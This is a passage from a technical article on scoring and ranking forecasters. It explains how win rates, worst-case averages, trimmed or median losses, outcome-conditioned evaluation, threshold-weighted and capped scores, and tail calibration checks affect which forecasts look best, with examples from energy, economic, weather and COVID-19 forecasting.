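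Shchur and colleagues note that win rates do not reflect the size of a difference and change when new models join. New entrants can also reverse the order of two existing models. Suppose X beats Y on two tasks out of three. Two weaker models then join. Both lose to X and Y on those two tasks, but on the third they beat X and lose to Y. X now wins six of its nine comparisons and Y wins seven, so Y moves ahead although neither model's forecasts have changed.

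EnergyBench's main ranking has the same limitation. It treats each day and series as a race and converts the wins into a chess-style rating, where beating a strong opponent counts for more. One entry, a decision-tree model trained on two years of data, had a lower error than the grid operators in only 44% of their shared wind and solar races, but its total error on those races was about the same as theirs because it won by larger margins than it lost by. A rating based on wins alone would put the operators ahead. Genov and colleagues publish the total errors next to the ratings and suggest that a later version should account for margins.

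A win rate is more informative with a margin of equivalence, within which two errors count as a draw. *ModelRadar* (Cerqueira, Roque and Soares, 2025) compares 24 forecasting methods on 75,797 monthly and quarterly series and counts a draw when two errors differ by less than 10%. NHITS, a neural network, performed best on average. It drew with ETS, an automatic form of exponential smoothing, on a substantial share of series, and the two had comparable records of wins, draws and losses. ETS had a worse average because it did worse in its worst cases. The margin doesn't reveal this weakness, since a loss by 11% counts the same as a loss by 1,000%.

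### Averages over the worst cases

To make such failures visible, Cerqueira and colleagues report the average error over the 10% of series on which each method did worst. They call it expected shortfall, after the risk measure used in finance. If L₍₁₎ is the largest of n losses, L₍₂₎ the next largest and so on, it is

$$ES_{10\%}=\frac{1}{0.1\,n}\sum_{j=1}^{0.1\,n}L_{(j)}.$$

For the ten worst periods of the invented record, this gives 12.7 for A, 8.3 for B and 18.6 for C, so B is best, as it is by the ordinary mean.

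On the 75,797 series, NHITS had both the best average error and the best worst-case average, but the two measures ranked the other methods differently. ETS had the second-best average error but was among the methods that struggled in their worst cases. LightGBM, a decision-tree method, had a poor average error but the second-best worst-case result. The error measure keeps these differences small because it divides each error by the average size of the forecast and the outcome, so it cannot exceed 200%. A forecast ten times the outcome scores 164%, and one a thousand times the outcome scores just under 200%, although its consequences could be far worse.

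An ordinary average can also favour the riskier method. In an example from Spiliotis and colleagues, two methods forecast 100 series from a later round of the M-competition. The first had a lower average error than the second (12.27% against 12.42%) and was more accurate on most of the series, but its largest error was 80.64%, against 46.28% for the second. Neither the mean nor the win rate reflects this difference, and a business that could not survive an 80% error should choose the second method.

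Worst-case averages ignore how a forecaster does outside the worst 10% of cases, and they depend on fewer observations than the mean. If the invented record had contained no crisis, the average over the ten worst periods would have been 1.0 for A, 1.2 for B and 0.9 for C, so C, the forecaster most exposed to crises, would have looked safest.

The worst 10% may also be different series for each method, so the comparison mixes how badly a method fails with which series it fails on. Cerqueira and colleagues therefore also compared the methods on the same series, the 10% on which a seasonal naive forecast did worst. Simple exponential smoothing had the lowest average error on these series, ahead of NHITS. But NHITS was best again when they averaged only the worst 10% of each method's results within that set.

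## What trimming leaves out, and scores that keep honest forecasts optimal

A proper score guarantees only that an honest forecast minimizes expected loss, which the ordinary average estimates. A median or trimmed mean of the same losses estimates a different quantity, and a forecaster judged by either can often do better by reporting a probability they don't believe.

### How a median rewards overconfidence

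Suppose an event has a 3% chance of happening in each period. One forecaster always says 3%, and another always says 0.1%. The table gives their logarithmic losses over a long record.

| | Says 3% | Says 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the event doesn't happen | 0.030 | 0.001 |
| Loss if it happens | 3.51 | 6.91 |
| Expected loss | 0.135 | 0.208 |
| Median loss | 0.030 | 0.001 |
| Average without the worst 5% of losses | 0.030 | 0.001 |

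The honest forecaster's expected loss is about a third lower. But the event doesn't occur in 97% of periods, and the median loss depends only on those, so the overconfident forecaster's median is 30 times lower. For any event with a chance below one half, the median loss in a long record is −ln(1 − p), where p is the reported probability. This is lowest at p = 0, so someone who believes the chance is 40% would get the best median by reporting 0%.

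Trimming the worst 5% of losses usually has the same effect. In a record of 100 periods, it removes every event if there are five or fewer, so the overconfident forecaster scores better in 92% of records. With the ordinary average, that forecaster scores better only in the 5% of records where the event never happens.

Switching to a bounded score doesn't help if the evaluator still takes the median, because the median Brier score is also lowest for a report of 0%. The average of a bounded score needs less trimming, but it is less sensitive to differences between forecasters. The expected Brier scores of the two forecasters are 0.0291 and 0.0299, only 3% apart, and after 100 periods the overconfident one has the better average in 19% of records. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) describes the choice of score as a value judgment about how different two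 small probabilities are.

Trimming a fixed share of the losses causes this problem. If the share shrinks as the record grows, as in Oliveira and Orenstein's method, the honest forecaster eventually scores best.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Newspapers and courts often do the opposite of trimming and judge forecasts only after a disaster. In 2009 an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila. In 2012 a court convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter for not warning the public, though Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) cites the case as an example of how judging forecasts only after disasters rewards forecasters who always predict one.

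They demonstrate this with 10,000 simulated outcomes. Each outcome is the sum of a predictable part, with variance 1/3, and noise, with variance 2/3. The first of three forecasters knows the predictable part and the size of the noise, so no forecast based on the same information can be better. The second knows only the overall distribution of outcomes. The third, the extremist, knows as much as the first but adds 2.5 to every forecast.

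| | Absolute error, all outcomes | Absolute error, highest 5% | Logarithmic loss, all outcomes | Logarithmic loss, highest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal forecaster | 0.64 | 1.35 | 1.22 | 2.30 |
| Overall distribution only | 0.80 | 2.04 | 1.42 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 | 5.90 | 1.88 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster over all outcomes but the best over the highest 5%. Very high outcomes mostly result from large, unpredictable noise. Outcomes in the top 5% average about 2.1, of which only a third was predictable on average. The ideal forecast is therefore about 1.4 too low in these cases, while the extremist's is about 1.1 too high. When noise is a small part of the outcome, the ideal forecaster is best on the extremes as well, so the dilemma is worst in fields such as macroeconomics and seismology, where outcomes are hard to predict.

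A formula gives the best dishonest report. Suppose the true density of outcomes is g(y), and the evaluator multiplies a proper score by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome. The report with the lowest expected score is then

$$f(y)=\frac{w(y)\,g(y)}{\int w(z)\,g(z)\,dz}.$$

Keeping only extreme outcomes means setting w to 1 above a threshold and 0 below it, so the best report assigns zero probability to everything below the threshold. Dropping the extreme outcomes reverses the weights, and the best report then gives extremes no probability. In the simulation, the forecaster who knows only the overall distribution could cut the logarithmic loss by 0.05 in every remaining period by assigning zero probability to the top 5% of outcomes.

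The dilemma also appears in real forecasts. Lerch and colleagues compared models of US economic growth over 106 quarters from 1985 to 2011, including a simple autoregressive model and a flexible one whose coefficients and volatility changed over time. The flexible model had the lower logarithmic loss for the current quarter, 0.83 against 1.04. On the roughly 10% of quarters with growth below 0.1%, the simple model had the lower loss, 1.63 against 2.02. The flexible model could really be weaker in slumps, but this comparison uses only about 11 quarters. A result for inflation is harder to take at face value, because on the quarters with the highest inflation, all four models in the study seemed to forecast better four quarters ahead than for the current quarter.

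### Choosing periods by outcome, by loss or in advance

The earlier advice to define recessions by what people knew beforehand also applies to other kinds of dangerous periods. The table gives the reported probability that minimises the average logarithmic loss over a long record when an event has a 3% chance of happening.

| Periods the evaluator keeps | Best report |
|---|---|
| All | 3% |
| Those in which the event happened | 100% |
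| Those in which it didn't happen | 0% |
| The 95% with the smallest losses | 0% |
| Those with a warning sign beforehand | The chance given the warning sign |

Selecting periods by loss differs from selecting them by outcome because the forecast affects which periods are removed. The overconfident forecaster says 0.1% and so incurs a huge loss every time the event occurs, and trimming then removes that period.

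Choosing which periods to score before the outcomes are known keeps honest forecasts optimal, because an honest report minimises the expected loss in each period and therefore in any group of periods chosen this way. Suppose a warning sign appears in 10% of periods. The event has a 21% chance when the sign appears and a 1% chance otherwise, so its overall chance is 3%. In the periods with a warning, a forecaster who says 21% has an expected logarithmic loss of 0.51, against 0.76 for one who always says 3%. These periods also contain 70% of all events, so an evaluator who scores only them can learn a lot about performance when the danger is high, without rewarding exaggerated forecasts.

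Lerch and colleagues note that grouping cases by the forecast also causes no problem when checking calibration, which is whether events happen as often as forecast. For ranking forecasters, it is safer to choose periods using a sign that none of them controls, because a forecaster could otherwise alter a forecast to keep a difficult period out of the comparison.

### Threshold-weighted scores

Another way to emphasise extremes is to keep every period and put the weight inside the score. The most common starting point is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which extends absolute error to full probability forecasts. If F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most z, and y is the actual outcome,

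$$\text{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(z)-\mathbb 1\{y\le z\}\big)^2\,dz.$$

The term in the integral is the Brier score for the question "will the outcome be at most z?", and the CRPS adds it up over all z. The threshold-weighted version multiplies each of these questions by a weight:

$$\text{twCRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}w(z)\,\big(F(z)-\mathbb 1\{y\le z\}\big)^2\,dz.$$

The weight depends on the question z and not on the outcome y, so the score stays proper. With a weight of 1 above a threshold t and 0 below it, the score equals the ordinary CRPS computed after raising every forecast value and outcome below t to t. *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) calls the twCRPS the most widely used threshold-weighted score.

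Suppose each summer day has a 10% chance of reaching 40 degrees and otherwise reaches 25, and the threshold is 35.

| Forecast | Loss on a 25-degree day | Loss on a 40-degree day | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of 40 degrees | 0.05 | 4.05 | 0.45 |
| Always 40 degrees | 5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Never 40 degrees | 0 | 5 | 0.5 |

A forecaster who always predicts 40 degrees would have a perfect record if only the hot days were scored. Under this score, they lose 5 on every ordinary day, and the honest forecast has the lowest expected loss.

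In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, this score restores the right order, with 0.018 for the ideal forecaster, 0.019 for the one who knows only the overall distribution, and 0.575 for the extremist. It clearly separates the extremist from the other two but barely separates those two from each other. In the US growth data, the flexible model is ahead again, by 0.052 to 0.062.

Weighting doesn't make a short record more informative. As in Coelho's comparisons, the forecaster who gave extremes less probability is ahead until one occurs. In one experiment with records of 100 periods, the true distribution had a heavy upper tail. One forecast mixed that distribution with a normal one, and the other was normal. As the threshold rose, Diebold–Mariano tests based on the weighted score significantly favored the mixture less often and the normal forecast more often. The unweighted logarithmic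 score has a theoretical advantage when one of the two forecasts is the true distribution, because the likelihood ratio test is then the most powerful test possible, and a Diebold–Mariano test on logarithmic scores comes close to it.

The dilemma has recently arisen in a dispute about weather models. Several studies found that physics-based models still predict extremes better than AI models, but some of these studies scored only the cases in which an extreme occurred. Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, object that scoring only those cases favours whichever model predicts extremes more often. AI models trained on squared error learn to predict the mean of the possible outcomes, which is seldom extreme.

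One study compared three AI models with the high-resolution physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, using forecasts from 702 starting times in 2020 at 29,040 points around the globe. It converted each model's single-valued forecasts into probabilities, assuming only that a higher forecast should never imply lower outcomes, and then applied the threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score (twCRPS). GraphCast and FuXi, two of the AI models, gave the most informative forecasts in most settings, and the ranking hardly changed even for record-breaking thresholds. Because the study used the same data to convert the forecasts and to evaluate them, the scores measure how informative each model could be after ideal correction, not how it performed in use.

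Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) avoid that step in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* by testing AI models that produce probabilities directly. These models forecast record-breaking heat over land better than the European Centre's ensemble in every region and at every lead time examined. Weather station measurements confirmed the result.

### Transforming outcomes before scoring

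An evaluator who wants extremes to count for less can take logarithms of the forecasts and outcomes before scoring them. Bosse and colleagues explain that this amounts to redefining what the forecasters predict, so the score stays proper. For the CRPS, the transformed score is

$$\text{CRPS}(F_{\log},\log y),\qquad F_{\log}(x)=F(e^x).$$

Taking logarithms of the scores, rather than of the outcomes, can favor overconfident forecasts. Bosse and colleagues show this with outcomes whose logarithm is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The average CRPS is lowest for a forecaster who reports a standard deviation of 1, whether or not the evaluator takes logarithms of the outcomes first. The average logarithm of the CRPS is lowest for one who reports 0.9. The effect can be much larger for rare events. In the 3% example, the geometric mean of the losses, which also averages logarithms,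 is 0.035 for the honest forecaster and 0.0013 for the one who says 0.1%.

The transformation may use anything known at the time of the forecast, such as a country's population or last week's cases, but not the outcome itself. Suppose next week's cases are equally likely to be 50 or 150, and the evaluator divides each loss by the outcome. The lower outcome then counts three times as much, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving it a 75% chance instead of the true 50%. Percentage errors have this fault as well as their problem with small denominators. Strictly speaking, dividing a forecaster's average score by a baseline's also makes the score improper, but Bosse and colleagues note that this is established practice and most people consider it harmless.

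The logarithmic scale suits epidemic forecasts because infections multiply. If a forecast starts from the correct current number, its error on the logarithmic scale after t weeks is t times the error in the weekly growth rate. On the original scale, overestimating the growth rate produces a larger error than underestimating it by the same amount. For a two-week forecast, overestimating the weekly rate by 0.1 makes the forecast 22% too high, while underestimating it by 0.1 makes it 18% too low.

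Bosse and colleagues applied both scales to seven models in the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub. The order of the models was mostly the same on both scales for any single forecast, but rankings by average score changed considerably, because the logarithmic scale penalizes missing the start of a wave more and missing the downturn after a peak less. On the logarithmic scale, the ILM-EKF model, which had often overshot, improved its relative score for cases. The Hub's baseline did worse because its ranges often reached down to zero, which makes them extremely wide in relative terms. The Hub's ensemble, which combines the submitted forecasts, came first on both scales.

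The logarithmic scale also evened out the influence of large and small predictions. Typical scores for predictions of 10 and 100,000 cases differed by a factor of about 2, compared with more than 10 after a square-root transformation. Users who care about both absolute and relative errors could use a weighted sum of the scores on the original and logarithmic scales, which would still be proper.

For unweighted logarithmic scores the question of scale doesn't arise, since any strictly increasing transformation leaves the difference between two forecasters unchanged.

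### Putting the cap inside the score

A simpler transformation is to cap forecasts and outcomes at a fixed level, which is the same as using a threshold-weighted score with a weight of 0 above the cap. If the cap for electricity prices is €300 per megawatt-hour, an evening at €1,500 counts as €300, and for prices above the cap, forecasters only need the right probability of reaching it. Unlike Winsorising, which caps losses after the evaluator has seen them, this method caps forecasts and outcomes at a level chosen in advance.

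Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*, cap distances instead. The CRPS has a second form, as the average distance between the forecast and the outcome minus half the average distance between two independent draws from the forecast. They replace each distance by the smaller of itself and a constant c:

$$\text{rCRPS}(F,y)=E\big[\min(|X-y|,c)\big]-\tfrac12\,E\big[\min(|X-X'|,c)\big].$$

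X and X′ are the two draws. This robust CRPS can't exceed c, and it is still proper because the cap also applies to the second term, which accounts for the forecast's spread.

One of their examples has two models and two outcomes. The first outcome is 0, and both models forecast 0, the first with a standard deviation of 0.01 and the second with 0.1. The second outcome is 0.5, but the models forecast 5 and 4.9, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.85. The second model has the better (lower) average CRPS, 1.97 against 2.02, because its forecast of the second outcome was slightly less wrong. The robust version with c = 1 ranks the first model ahead, with a score of 0.334 against 0.340.

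A fixed c protects only against misses that are large in absolute terms. If some quantities vary much more than others, the cap reduces the weight of the variable ones and has no effect on a surprise in a stable one. A cap proportional to each quantity's true uncertainty would solve this, but nobody knows that uncertainty, and Bolin and Wallin describe constructing such a proper score as an open problem. Setting c from a reference forecast might work in practice.

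They also propose a scaled CRPS, which divides the forecast error by the forecast's spread and adds a penalty for wide forecasts. It remains proper and stops the most variable quantities from dominating an average, but the loss from a single outlier is still unbounded.

### Checking the tail directly

No average of proper scores can guarantee that a forecaster has the tail right, because for any proper score, some forecasts with the wrong kind of tail have an expected score arbitrarily close to that of the true distribution. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024) prove in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* that using several scores together doesn't solve the problem, and they propose two checks on the forecasts themselves.

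The first concerns how often outcomes exceed a high threshold t. It divides the actual number of exceedances by the number that the forecasts implied:

$$\text{occurrence ratio}=\frac{\sum_{i}\mathbb 1\{y_i>t\}}{\sum_{i}\big(1-F_i(t)\big)}.$$

A ratio of 2 means that extremes were twice as common as forecast. The second check concerns their size. For each exceedance, the evaluator computes

$$z_i=\frac{F_i(y_i)-F_i(t)}{1-F_i(t)},$$

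which is the forecast probability of a smaller exceedance, given that one occurs. If the forecasts are right, these values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Too many values near 1 mean that the forecast tails are too light.

Forecasts need to pass both checks. A forecaster who makes every extreme ten times too likely, but gets their relative sizes right, passes the second check and fails the first. The occurrence ratio detects this exaggeration because it uses every period, including the quiet ones.

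Allen and colleagues applied the checks to 81,548 one-day rainfall forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe. Statistical correction made the forecasts reasonably well calibrated overall, but their tails were too light above 5, 10 and 15 millimetres, and increasingly so at higher thresholds. This evidence is solid because around 400 outcomes exceeded even the highest threshold. The invented record is far too short for such a check. A forecaster who gave each period a 1% chance of a crisis would have an occurrence ratio of 3, but even if 1% were correct, three or more crises would occur in 100 periods 8% of the time.

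A tail check can't replace a score, because it doesn't measure how informative a forecast is. A forecaster who issues the same long-run distribution every day can pass both checks without distinguishing a dangerous day from a safe one.

Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, tried to build the checks into training. They forecast wind speeds three days ahead at 124 British weather stations and counted speeds above 12.5 metres per second, about the highest 2.5%, as extreme. Ordinary training minimises the average CRPS. They added to it either a penalty for tail miscalibration, which combines the two checks, or the threshold-weighted CRPS. The table shows the changes from ordinary training for one strength of each added term.

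| Model | Added term | Tail miscalibration | Overall miscalibration | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Tail penalty | −65% | +187% | +4.8% |
| Linear | twCRPS | −45% | +14% | +0.1% |
| Neural network | Tail penalty | −2% | +16% | +0.1% |
| Neural network | twCRPS | −49% | −10% | +0.1% |
| Generative network | Tail penalty | −57% | +42% | +1.0% |
| Generative network | twCRPS | −49% | −1% | +0.2% |

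The 187% increase is from a small base, because the linear model was already well calibrated overall, and it was smaller in absolute terms than the improvement in the tail. Even so, the threshold-weighted score looks like the better choice in this study, since it improved the tails of all three models by almost half while making the models' forecasts only slightly worse elsewhere.

Wessel and colleagues also trained the neural network 100 times in the ordinary way, changing only the random elements of training. The 100 versions had almost the same CRPS and overall calibration, but their tails were reasonable in some cases and badly wrong in others. A user who picked a version by its average score would have chosen its tail almost at random.

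### Whether extreme periods should count

An insurer pays for its worst year in full, and a central bank can't leave a slump out of its mandate. For users like these, total loss measures the harm from relying on a forecaster. Anyone who followed A instead of B through the invented record lost 25.6 more, and it doesn't matter to them that the difference came from three periods. Lerch and colleagues take a similar position for a different reason, arguing that the only real remedy for the forecaster's dilemma is to evaluate all available cases.

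People who want to limit the influence of extreme periods often want to know which forecaster has more skill, and one draw can count far too much in that comparison. On the evening when electricity cost €1,500, the squared errors of forecasts of €70 and €90 differed by 56,800. That is the same as the total difference over 142 evenings on which the higher forecast is exactly right and the lower one is off by €20. Neither forecaster foresaw the power plant failure, and the evening is hardly 142 times as informative about their skill as an ordinary one.

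This argument is weaker for the logarithmic score, where a differential measures how much more probable one forecaster considered the outcome than the other did. When the 3% event happens, the honest forecaster had given it 30 times the other's probability. The event outweighs about 115 quiet periods because it provides that much more evidence, so trimming it discards the most informative period in the record.

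This evidence is reliable only if the forecasts have realistic tails, though. Suppose two normal forecasts have a standard deviation of 1 degree and are centred on 20 and 21 degrees. If the temperature reaches 31, the logarithmic score favours the second by odds of about 36,000 to 1. A miss of ten standard deviations mostly shows that both forecasts had tails that were much too light, and is little help in judging which forecaster predicts temperature better. A capped score is reasonable here, provided the evaluator sets the cap before seeing the outcomes.

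Sometimes a cap also matches what the user could lose. If a reinsurer covers all of an insurer's claims above €50 million a year, the insurer can cap both forecasts and outcomes at that level without ignoring any cost it would bear. The reinsurer needs a score that focuses on the amount above €50 million, because it pays only that part.
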